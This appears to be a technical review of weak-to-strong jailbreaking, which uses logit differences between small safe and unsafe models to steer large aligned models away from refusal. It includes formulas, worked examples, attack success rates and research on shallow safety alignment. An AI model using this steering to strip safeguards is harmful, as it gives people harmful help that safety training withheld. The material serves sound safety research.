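# Weak-to-strong jailbreaking and the reversal of safety training through logit and weight differences

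## What safety training changes and how the change can be copied

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and the companies that release these models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is any method of getting the model to answer anyway. Most jailbreaks rely on the wording of the prompt, but a smaller family uses arithmetic. Someone takes two versions of a model, one with safety training and one without, subtracts the first from the second, and uses the difference to push a model's output away from refusal. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the difference from a pair of small models and applies it to a much larger one. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the difference between a safety-trained model and its own earlier version. Both attacks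 borrow their arithmetic from older work that aimed to make models cleaner and more useful, and the arithmetic is easiest to learn from that work.

### From tokens to refusals

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, and the way text is split varies from model to model. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that the tokenizer of the open model OLMo2 cuts "Hello world" into two tokens, the second being "world" together with the space before it.

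Given the tokens so far, the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. This raw score is the logit, and it can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Taking the exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to one. In a loop called decoding, separate software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This software is ordinary code outside the model, so whoever runs the model can rewrite it.

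Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts a very large and varied body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but it often continues a question with more questions, and it continues hateful text with more hateful text. Developers then train it on a much smaller, carefully chosen set of examples and human preferences to produce an aligned model, which answers helpfully and refuses harmful requests. The term "pre-trained" is sometimes used more loosely. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, also apply it to a model that has learned to follow instructions but has been given no safety guidelines, which makes sense because they focus on the step that adds safety.

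A refusal is just a particular kind of text. After a harmful request, an aligned model gives high probability to tokens such as "I" and "cannot", whereas the base model would spread its probability over other continuations.

### Two places to find the difference

Since alignment starts from a base model and ends with an aligned one, its effect is whatever separates the two, and there are two places to measure it. One is in the predictions. For a given text so far, and for each token in the vocabulary,

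logit shift = log p_aligned(token) − log p_base(token)

The shift is positive if alignment made the token more likely at that point and negative if it made the token less likely. The name mixes logits with log probabilities, but this is harmless. A token's log probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for the entire vocabulary, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one cancels that constant.

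The other place is in the weights. If θ stands for the full list of a model's weights, then

alignment vector = θ_aligned − θ_base

The weight difference is one very long list of numbers that stays the same for every prompt, whereas the logit shift depends on the prompt, and anyone using it has to recompute it at every token.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the logit shift captures safety. They took harmful requests from a public dataset in which people had marked one response as better and another as worse. For each whole response, they subtracted the base model's log probability from the aligned model's. Across the model families they tested, this difference was higher for safe responses than for harmful ones. It therefore works as a score for safe behavior, even though nobody trained it as one.

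The subtraction captures more than safety training, because the second stage of training also teaches a model to follow instructions, adopt a polite tone and lay out an answer in steps.

### Copying the shift from one model to another

Suppose a developer has a small model in two versions, tuned and untuned, and a large model that has had no tuning. The developer can take the shift from the small pair and add it to the large model's predictions:

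log p_new = log p_large + α (log p_small,tuned − log p_small,untuned) − log Z

Here α, the amplification factor, sets how strongly the shift applies, and Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. The method multiplies each token's probability under the large model by the ratio of the two small models' probabilities, raised to the power α, and then divides by Z.

In a toy example with invented numbers, only two tokens can follow a harmful request, "Sorry" and "Sure". The large untuned model gives them probabilities of 20% and 80%. The small untuned model gives them 25% and 75%, and the small tuned model gives them 75% and 25%. Tuning has thus tripled the probability of "Sorry" in the small model and cut that of "Sure" to a third. With α = 1, applying the same factors to the large model turns its 20% into 60% and its 80% into about 27%, which rescale to roughly 69% and 31%. "Sorry" is now the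 more likely token, although the large model's weights are unchanged. With α = 2, the probability of "Sorry" rises to about 95%.

The log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with α, as *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains. The paper also cautions that the effect of a given α depends on how much tuning changed the small model. An α of 2 doubles the shift, which does little if tuning barely changed the model but can be drastic if tuning changed it a great deal. Comparing α across different pairs of models is therefore not very informative.

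Three papers developed this formula between 2021 and 2024. The models they used are now several generations old, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used this method to keep a model from producing toxic text. Instead of a tuned and an untuned model, they used two small models, an "expert" tuned on inoffensive online comments and an "anti-expert" tuned on toxic ones, so that the difference favored clean text over toxic text. They applied it to GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019, and drew 25 continuations for each of 10,000 innocuous prompts. The chance of at least one toxic continuation, as judged by an automatic classifier, fell from 0.520 to 0.128. The text became somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure, though human raters judged it as fluent as GPT-2's own. The raters also agreed that toxicity had gone down.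 They were asked partly because such classifiers are known to overrate toxicity in text that mentions minority groups. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 available only through OpenAI's interface, which gave just the 100 most probable tokens at each step. The chance of a toxic continuation there fell from 0.515 to 0.111.

The second paper, *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), examines what a model gains from pretraining and what it gains from later tuning. A tuned model's probability for a response equals the base model's probability multiplied by the ratio of the tuned probability to the base probability. The logarithm of that ratio can be read as a reward for the behavior that tuning encouraged. The paper's technique, emulated fine-tuning, takes the ratio from models of one size and the base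 probability from a model of another. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on Llama 2, Meta's open model family from 2023, by adding the difference in log-probabilities between the 7-billion-weight chat and base versions to the log-probabilities of the 70-billion-weight base model.

The identity holds for whole responses, but rescaling exactly would require summing over every possible response, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale token by token as an approximation.

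The paper illustrates this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, but the wrong one. The large base model favors the right city but also puts weight on his year of birth, which is irrelevant to the question. Combining the two makes the right city the top answer. Averaged over three model families and two sets of questions, this combination achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a fully tuned large model shows over a small tuned one. GPT-4 judged accuracy, and it agreed with human annotators on only 61% of a sample of 100 responses, although when the researchers reviewed 30 of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. Enlarging the small tuned and untuned models instead of the base model mostly improved helpfulness. Roughly, the large model supplies the knowledge and the small pair supplies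 the manner of answering, which is why the borrowed shift is useful.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, turned the idea into a practical substitute for tuning, which they called proxy-tuning. Again the shift came from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 pair. When they applied it to the 70-billion-weight base model, it closed 88% of the gap between that model and Meta's own tuned version, on average over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. The average conceals a wide spread:

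| Test (Llama 2, 70 billion weights) | Base model | Base model plus borrowed shift | Tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations of hateful prompts | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wins on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Arithmetic word problems solved | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |

The shift transferred safe behavior from the small models to the large one completely, but it closed only about half the gap on arithmetic. This might be expected from the division of labor described above, since declining to continue a hateful list takes no knowledge that the small model lacks.

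The same experiments show that the shift includes a tendency to refuse. Liu and colleagues recorded which tokens gained the most probability on a set of misleading questions, this time with the 13-billion-weight base model. "There", as in "There is no scientific", and "provide", as in "I cannot provide", were near the top. As they raised α from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of truthful answers kept rising, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4 and then fell. They tentatively attribute this fall to the model declining to answer more often.

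How close the result comes to real tuning depends on the assumption that tuning would have moved the large model's logits in the same direction as the small model's. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applies the same formula to models that have seen data from after the date they are supposed to forecast from. It states that some choice of small models and α recovers the target exactly if the difference is linear in the logits, but that otherwise there may be no such choice. The arithmetic scores in the table probably reflect a partial failure of the assumption.

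### What has to match

Adding the scores only makes sense if the models share a vocabulary. If entry 5,000 is "cat" in one vocabulary and "because" in the other, the sum is meaningless. This is the only structural requirement, so the models can differ in size by a factor of ten, as they did in the Llama 2 experiments, and can come from different families.

The two models no longer always need to share a tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues built a method that converts a model's predictions over tokens into predictions over single bytes, the units in which computers store text, as the model runs. Bytes are the same for every model, so a shift computed from one model can be applied to another with a different tokenizer. They list transferring post-training from one model to another among the method's applications.

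Weight differences are much harder to reuse than logit differences. To add an alignment vector to a model, one adds each number in the vector to the model's weight in the same position. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), which popularized this kind of subtraction under the name "task vector", notes that this works only between models of the same architecture. A vector of 7 billion numbers cannot be added to a model with 70 billion weights. Matching architecture may not be enough either, because the models in all of the paper's experiments had also started from the same pretrained weights. The effect of a weight change is also harder to predict than that of a logit shift. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists adding, negating and scaling such vectors as the basic operations of model editing today, but warns that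 weights interact in highly nonlinear ways, so the sum of two changes can have effects that neither had alone.

The weight route produces a single ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than the original, whereas the logit route runs three models side by side, one large and two small, throughout generation. However, the weight route requires full access to the model's weights, so only the logit route can be used against a model that exposes its predictions but not its weights.

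### The sign of the shift

Liu and colleagues also used DExperts to steer the sentiment of a text, with one small model tuned on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. They set α to +3.2 for positive continuations and −3.2 for negative ones, and changed nothing else. At the end of the paper, they wrote that any method for controlling toxicity carries a risk of dual use, since someone could use it to generate hateful text automatically.

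Others have since used the negative sign for beneficial purposes. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) tunes a copy of a protein-generating model toward toxic proteins, then steers the original away from the copy. The ALE paper uses the reverse direction for auditing. It places the tuned model at −1 and the base model at 0, then moves past 0, where a failure that tuning had made rare should become common enough to count. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses logit differences to identify what a developer tuned a model to do. It cites a section on amplifying such differences in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the company's tests of that model.

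In the toy case above, setting α = −1 lowers the large model's probability for "Sorry" from 20% to about 3%. The same formula made the model refuse when α had the opposite sign, so it can be used to either strengthen or weaken refusal.

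## Why refusal depends on the first few tokens

Several groups of researchers have found that safety training mostly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer. Once the first few words of a harmful answer have been written, an aligned model tends to continue much as an unsafe one would. It can therefore be enough for a small pair of models to steer the large one for a few tokens, even if the answer runs to hundreds.

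### Measuring the difference token by token

To compare two models at a given point in a text, researchers usually compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For models P and Q with the same text so far,

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over the vocabulary of P(token) × log [P(token) ÷ Q(token)]

The logarithm is the logit shift between the two models, so the KL divergence is the average shift, weighted by each token's probability under P. It is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as their probabilities differ more. In the toy example above, the small tuned model gave "Sorry" 75% and the untuned one gave it 25%, so the divergence is about 0.55. If tuning had raised "Sorry" only to 30%, the divergence would be about 0.006.

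Zhao and colleagues measured the divergence between the next-token probabilities of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model and those of an unsafe copy, which they had trained further until it answered more than 95% of malicious questions. They used ordinary questions and harmful ones from AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. The answers ran to at most 256 tokens, and the results were averaged over 500 samples. The divergence was high at the first tokens, then fell steeply and later more slowly. The overlap between the two models' ten most probable next tokens started at about 50% and passed 60% as the answer grew longer.

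At every step, Zhao and colleagues took the unsafe model's token and fed it to all the models. By the twentieth token of the answer to a harmful question, the safe model is predicting the next word of a harmful answer that the unsafe model has written. On its own, it would usually have refused at the start and never reached that text. The later figures therefore describe an aligned model after a harmful answer has begun. This isn't its normal situation, but it is the one an attacker tries to create.

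The divergence also fell on ordinary questions, not just harmful ones. Some of the fall probably occurs because any text gets easier to predict as it goes on. Zhao and colleagues also found that the 13-billion-weight chat model diverged more from the unsafe model than the 7-billion-weight one did, and they took this as a sign that stronger models resist better. They may be right, but the unsafe model is a modified copy of the smaller chat model, so the larger one would differ from it more anyway.

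### What the base model already does

The method came from earlier work on what alignment changes. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had aligned models answer 1,000 queries and checked how the base model ranked each token of each answer. With the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 pair, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Three pairs of models had similarly low shares of tokens outside the top three, at 5 to 7%. These tokens mostly expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Here", "cannot" and "sorry", while the facts in the answers came mostly from tokens the base model would have picked anyway. The models also differed less later in the answer. After about the fifth token, the aligned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

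These numbers somewhat overstate how superficial alignment is, because the base model was continuing an answer that the aligned model had started, and text that is already polite and well organized usually stays that way. A token's position also may not be what causes the two models to disagree. *Nudging* (2024) ran a similar comparison on larger models, including the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, and found that the aligned and base models disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain. A base model has the most ways to continue at the start of an answer, so the effects of uncertainty and position would be hard to separate there.

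Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes a base model's predictions mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. When given 330 harmful instructions, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma, Google's open model, began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

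"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested what base models do when the first words of their answer are written for them. With no words supplied, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%, as judged by GPT-4. When the answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Other refusal openings worked less well, but the rate was never higher than 16.4%. This is probably because pretraining text contains plenty of refusals, and people who start by refusing seldom go on to give the instructions. A base model can therefore already continue a refusal properly, and safety training can get most of its effect by making the model likely to start with one.

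Qi and colleagues also compared aligned and base models on harmful answers generated by a jailbroken GPT-3.5. The KL divergence between the models was again much higher over the first few tokens than over later tokens.

### The margin at the first token

In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) took the highest logit among a list of refusal tokens at the first position of the answer and subtracted the highest logit among a list of agreeing tokens. If the difference, or margin, is positive, the model leans toward refusing. They computed the margin for base and aligned versions of three small models on all 520 AdvBench instructions.

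| Model | Median margin, base | Median margin, aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | −3.8 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | +0.8 | +12.7 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | +2.4 | +14.8 |

Alignment widened the margin on 97.5 to 99.8% of the instructions, depending on the model. Because logits pass through an exponential, a margin of 1.5 makes the leading refusal token about 4.5 times as likely as the leading agreeing one, whereas a margin of 12.7 makes it more than 300,000 times as likely. Li and Liu also checked that refusals start at the first token. When the aligned models always chose their most probable token, 92.1 to 98.8% of first tokens were on the refusal list.

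To change the first token, a logit shift has to outweigh the large model's margin in favor of refusing. The difference between a small safe model and a small unsafe one will be about the right size if safety training widened the large model's margin by a similar amount. After the first few tokens, there is much less to outweigh. The two small models then give most tokens nearly the same probability, so the ratio between them is close to 1. Multiplying by it leaves the large model's predictions almost unchanged, so the large model determines most of the answer after the start.

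### Why training stops at the opening

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(remaining tokens, given the first)

If training pushes the first factor to nearly zero, the product is also nearly zero, even if the second factor is still close to 1. Testers who send harmful requests and read the replies would then find nothing wrong. But anyone who can set the first token bypasses the first factor, which was the only protection.

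Qi and colleagues explain why ordinary training tends to leave the second factor unchanged. In one common stage, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people, and nobody naturally writes an answer that starts giving harmful instructions and then refuses. In another, the model earns a reward for its own responses. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one. They propose adding artificial examples of answers that begin harmfully and then refuse.

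Two later papers offer explanations based on the gradient, which training uses to adjust a model's weights. The gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would improve the result. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that when the text so far strongly determines what comes next, the gradient for later tokens is small whatever the training objective, so most of the learning happens at the tokens that start the refusal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that early tokens influence every prediction after them and so receive gradient from many terms of the training objective at once.

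### What the explanation gets right and where it falls short

If refusal depends on the opening of the answer, supplying a harmful opening should produce a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the Llama 2 chat model with the first tokens of harmful answers they had prepared. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests the model answered, rose from close to zero to 42.1% with five tokens and 51.5% with ten, but only to 57.0% with forty. The opening therefore matters a great deal, but it doesn't fully determine whether the model gives a harmful answer. Supplying a single token has less effect, which suggests that refusal depends on the first few tokens and not on the first alone. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which forcing Llama 2 to begin with "Sure" succeeded only 33% of the time.

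If refusal depends on the first few tokens, training a model's safety away should change its predictions for those tokens most. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on a small set of harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few updates. The predictions for the first few tokens changed most.

An answer that opens with a refusal does not always keep refusing, though it did in the base models that Qi and colleagues tested. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested a 7-billion-weight coding model after further training on harmful data. For ten requests, the model's initial probability of refusing was between 0.3 and 0.6, and nine of the ten answers began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. Ten requests is a small sample, but the paper reports the same behavior at higher initial probabilities. The harmful training had evidently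 changed what comes after the opening as well, so the link between a refusal opening and a safe ending is a pattern learned in pretraining that further training can break.

A model's internal state can also contain information that its output doesn't reflect. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to see what information they hold. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart from the hidden states as the answer gets longer. The difference was clear only when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, not at ordinary tokens of the answer. This suggests that when a model continues a harmful answer, its hidden states still contain the information that the answer is harmful, but that information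 has little effect on the next word.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds the evidence compatible with shallow alignment in selected models and settings, but cautions that this evidence does not establish that training after pretraining affects only style. Most of the measurements described so far come from open models from 2023 and 2024, many with 7 billion weights or fewer.

### Models that reason before answering

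Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, so their first output token is no longer the first token of the answer. In principle, the reasoning gives them a chance to switch between complying and refusing before they answer.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that thinking tokens seldom help. They studied four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on several thousand harmful and harmless requests. A probe on the hidden state at the first token of reasoning could predict whether the model would refuse. Given one request that the model refused and one that it answered, the probe ranked them correctly 84 to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The first word itself predicted almost nothing, unlike in older models, where opening with "I cannot" signalled a refusal. They also cut the reasoning off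 after its first 20% and had the model answer from there eight times. The eight answers nearly always matched in whether they refused.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) give the reasoning a larger role. They picked requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and where the reasoning it wrote seemed to determine the outcome. They then regenerated the rest of the text from each successive sentence. For a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. In one case, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules, the outcome became settled more gradually. The two papers are more compatible than they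 first seem, because Yamaguchi and colleagues looked only at 32 undecided requests per model, while Ri and colleagues averaged over all requests, including the many where the outcome was never in doubt.

The first few tokens still matter a lot in these models, but they are now the start of the reasoning. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek's small distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families, and found that an internal signal associated with refusal dropped sharply at the first generated token. Most of the answers began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. Forcing the first token to be a safety-related one cut the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 37.4% to 4.5% for the Llama-based model, and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the Qwen-based one.

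The end of the reasoning can matter just as much. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, studied some of the same DeepSeek models with a different probe. The refusal signal climbed during the reasoning, levelled off at about the height seen in well-aligned models, and then collapsed over the last few tokens before the answer. Phi and Qwen3 models, which are better aligned, showed little or no collapse. Models that do show the collapse have a second weak point, just before the answer, that chat models without reasoning don't have.

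How deep the change goes therefore seems to depend on the training. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and reports that its KL divergence from the base model on harmful material stays high through the reasoning and the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request in writing and then state a decision before it answers. The divergence from an unaligned version spreads across the assessment, peaks around the decision, and fades once the answer is under way. The change is still concentrated, but later in the output, so a logit shift that led to the wrong decision might have as little left to overcome afterward as it does in Llama 2.

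## Steering a large aligned model with two small ones

The most direct way to remove the refusals from an open-weight model is to train it further on harmful examples. This works on large models as well as small ones, but training a model with 70 billion weights takes a great deal of hardware. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking instead trains a small model and uses the result to steer the large one as it generates text. It uses the same arithmetic as proxy-tuning, in which Liu, Han and colleagues used the difference between two small models to make a large base model behave like a tuned one. Zhao and colleagues use such a difference to make a large aligned model behave like an unsafe one. They first circulated the method in January 2024 and published it in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

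### The three models and the formula

Zhao and colleagues call the target, a large aligned model, the strong model. They run two small models, which they call weak, beside it. One is aligned and comes from the same family as the target. The other is unsafe, and in most of the experiments it is a copy of the small aligned model that the researchers trained until it stopped refusing. All three models must share a vocabulary.

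At each step, the three models process the request and the answer so far, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoding software combines the probabilities:

p_new(token) = p_strong(token) × [p_weak,unsafe(token) ÷ p_weak,safe(token)]^α ÷ Z

Here α is the amplification factor and Z the rescaling constant, as before. The software then picks a token, and all three models run again on the longer text. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives the proxy-tuning formula, with the unsafe small model replacing the tuned one and the safe small model replacing the untuned one.

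The fraction in brackets steers the large model's output. It is above 1 when the unsafe model gives a token a higher probability than the safe model does, below 1 when it gives a lower one, and exactly 1 when the two agree. Anything the small models have in common cancels out, including gaps in their knowledge. If the right technical term has a probability of 60% under the large model and 2% under each small one, the fraction is 1, so the small models' low probabilities don't reduce the term's weight. Zhao and colleagues compare the small models to a tugboat turning a cruise ship, which is apt because the large model still supplies nearly all the capability.

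### The first word of an answer

Suppose only three tokens can follow a harmful request: "Sorry", "Sure" and one other. The numbers here are invented, and α is 1.

| | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large safe model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Small safe model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Small unsafe model | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Unsafe ÷ safe | 0.0625 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Large model × that ratio | 0.056 | 0.400 | 0.075 |
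| After rescaling | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

The numbers in the fifth row add up to about 0.53, and dividing each by that total gives the last row. The large model would have refused nine times out of ten, but now it begins with "Sure" three times out of four, even though its weights and the wording of the request are unchanged.

The large model gives "Sorry" 18 times the probability of "Sure". The small safe model makes "Sorry" 8 times as likely as "Sure", and the small unsafe one makes "Sure" 16 times as likely as "Sorry", so their odds differ by a factor of 8 × 16 = 128. Steering multiplies the large model's odds of "Sure" over "Sorry" by 128^α. "Sure" becomes more likely than "Sorry" when 128^α is greater than 18, which requires α above about 0.6. At α = 0.5 "Sorry" is still the most likely token, at 53%. At α = 1.5 "Sure" reaches 91% and "Sorry" falls to 1%.

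Real models can favor refusing by much more than 18 to 1. Li and Liu measured a margin for a small Llama 3.2 model that corresponds to odds of more than 300,000 to 1. The attack can still work on such a model if the two small models differ by about as much, which may well happen if the same developer trained the small aligned model in the same way as the large one.

### A word in the middle

By the middle of the answer, the choice is no longer between refusing and complying, and the large model writes more or less by itself. Suppose it gives three possible continuations probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and both small models give them 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. The ratio of the unsafe small model's probability to the safe one's is 1 for each continuation, so the large model's probabilities don't change. If the unsafe model instead gives 0.52, 0.33 and 0.15, the result is about 0.62, 0.28 and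 0.10.

This is why the divergence between safe and unsafe models over the first few tokens matters so much for the attack. Zhao and colleagues call their method an automated version of prefilling, in which an attacker writes the start of the answer and the model continues from there. The small unsafe model supplies the opening, so the attacker no longer has to think of a suitable one for every request.

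The evidence that the steering matters only at the start is indirect. The small models steer every token until the answer ends, and none of the reported experiments switches them off partway through to see whether the large model continues the answer. In the closest comparison, the researchers put the first five tokens of the unsafe model's answer into the prompt. This succeeded on 31.2% of AdvBench requests with the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model but only 3.4% with the 70-billion-weight one. The comparison is not quite fair, since words in a prompt don't have the same effect as words the model appears to have written itself, but it leaves open how long the steering has to last for the larger model.

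### Five targets and two sets of requests

Zhao and colleagues attacked five open-weight models. Two were Llama 2 chat models, with 13 and 70 billion weights. The others were Vicuna, a chatbot based on Llama, and two Chinese models, Baichuan 2 and InternLM. The small models had 7 billion weights. The requests came from AdvBench and from MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 questions covering ten kinds of bad intent, such as fraud, theft and defamation. The researchers ran each experiment three times and averaged the results.

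These are the attack success rates on AdvBench:

| Target model | Without attack | Small unsafe model alone | Target under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 1.3% | 96.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 0.2% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion weights | 85.0% | not reported | 100.0% |
| InternLM, 20 billion weights | 92.1% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Baichuan 2, 13 billion weights | 67.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |

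On MaliciousInstruct, the success rate for the largest Llama 2 model rose from 0 to 100% with α = 1.5, but the attack doesn't seem to depend on the extra amplification. In a separate test, the researchers left α at 1 and gave the Llama 2 models a system prompt, which is a developer's standing instructions placed before the conversation. The success rates were between 96.5% and 100%. Raising α increased both the success rate and the automatic harm scores.

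The result depends much more on the choice of unsafe model. Training a small model to stop refusing takes some effort, so Zhao and colleagues also tried the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 base model in that role. The success rate against the 70-billion-weight model on AdvBench was only 35.7%. They still describe this as high, and it is far above 0.2%, but the attack is much weaker. A base model has learned neither to refuse nor to answer. In the invented example, it might give "Sorry" 0.20, "Sure" 0.10 and everything else 0.70. Putting these numbers into the formula lowers "Sorry" from 90% to 36% but raises "Sure" only from 5% to 8%, so the most likely result is some other token, which may not lead to an answer.

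Even a much smaller model can steer the target. The researchers also used a model with 1.3 billion weights, which other researchers had made by cutting a Llama 2 model down to 18% of its size. Steering with an unsafe version of it gave a 74.0% success rate against the 70-billion-weight model, which has more than fifty times as many weights.

They also tried the attack on 200 questions that GPT-4 had translated into Chinese and French. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model answered about 95% of them in either language. They then used an unsafe version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, to attack the 70-billion-weight version. The success rate was over 95% on MaliciousInstruct, the only set of requests they report for Llama 3. They give no figure for the model without the attack.

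### What the attack costs to run

The compute a model uses per token is roughly proportional to its number of weights. Two 7-billion-weight models therefore add 20% (14 ÷ 70) to the compute for a 70-billion-weight target, and two 1.3-billion-weight models add 3.7% (2.6 ÷ 70). The method adds little compute only if the target is much larger than the two small models. With a 13-billion-weight target, two 7-billion-weight models more than double the compute.

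Weak-to-strong jailbreaking may be slower in practice than the number of weights suggests. In *JULI*, a paper mainly about a different attack, Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025) timed several methods on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking with two helpers of about 1 billion weights each took 1.39 seconds, compared with 0.70 seconds for a version of the target that they had retrained directly, running alone. The helpers add about a quarter to the number of weights but nearly doubled the time. Some of the slowdown is probably overhead from running three models in turn, which better software might reduce.

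Zhao and colleagues say their attack needs "just one forward pass per example", by which they mean that it generates its answer once, without a search. A forward pass is one run of a model over a text, so generating any answer takes a run for every token, and this attack takes three, one for each model. They estimate that an attack that searches for an effective prompt needs about a thousand forward passes and a hundred backward passes, which are used in training and take more computation. Their count for their own method includes no backward passes, but it leaves out the training that produced the small unsafe model. That training is done once and then serves any number of requests.

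Direct training is competitive with steering when the target model is of modest size. Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on models with 13 billion weights. On AdvBench, the directly trained Llama 2 answered 93.7% of requests and the steered one 99.4%. For Vicuna the rates were 97.5% and 100%, but the directly trained version had a slightly higher harm score. The researchers suggest that the steered models did better overall because α exaggerates the difference between the small models. The comparison doesn't include the 70-billion-weight model, where avoiding direct training would save the most.

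### What the success rate counts

Zhao and colleagues calculated the attack success rate by counting an answer as a success if it contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. The rate can therefore include answers that change the subject, give vague advice or make no sense, as well as those that give dangerous instructions.

Without any attack, Vicuna answered 85.0% of the AdvBench requests, InternLM 92.1% and Baichuan 67.7%. For these three models, a final rate of 99% or more is a gain of 8 to 32 percentage points. The evidence that the attack overcomes safety training therefore comes mostly from the Llama models, which refused nearly everything before the attack.

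Other results in the paper show that the phrase test can greatly overstate harm. One of the attacks included for comparison tries many settings for the randomness of decoding and keeps the most harmful answer. On the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model, it had a success rate of 80.3% on AdvBench, but GPT-4 gave its answers an average harmfulness rating of only 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 2 is for answers that give a warning or some general information and contain nothing plainly objectionable, so most of the answers counted as successes were harmless.

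The phrase test can also err in the other direction, by counting harmful answers as refusals. With the base model as the unsafe helper, the success rate on the 70-billion-weight target was 35.7%, but the average GPT-4 rating was 3.36. If every answer counted as a refusal had a rating of 1 and every other answer had the top rating of 5, the average would be only about 2.4. One possible explanation is that many answers contained a refusal phrase but then complied. Another is that the average covers only some of the answers. Either way, the 35.7% success rate alone doesn't show that the base model is a poor helper.

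The unattacked Llama 2 model had a success rate of 38.0% on the French questions, against 1.3% on AdvBench, but its automatic harm score was lower on the French questions, at 0.90 against 1.12. It seems more likely that the model refused many of the French questions in words that weren't on the list of refusal phrases than that it answered more than a third of them.

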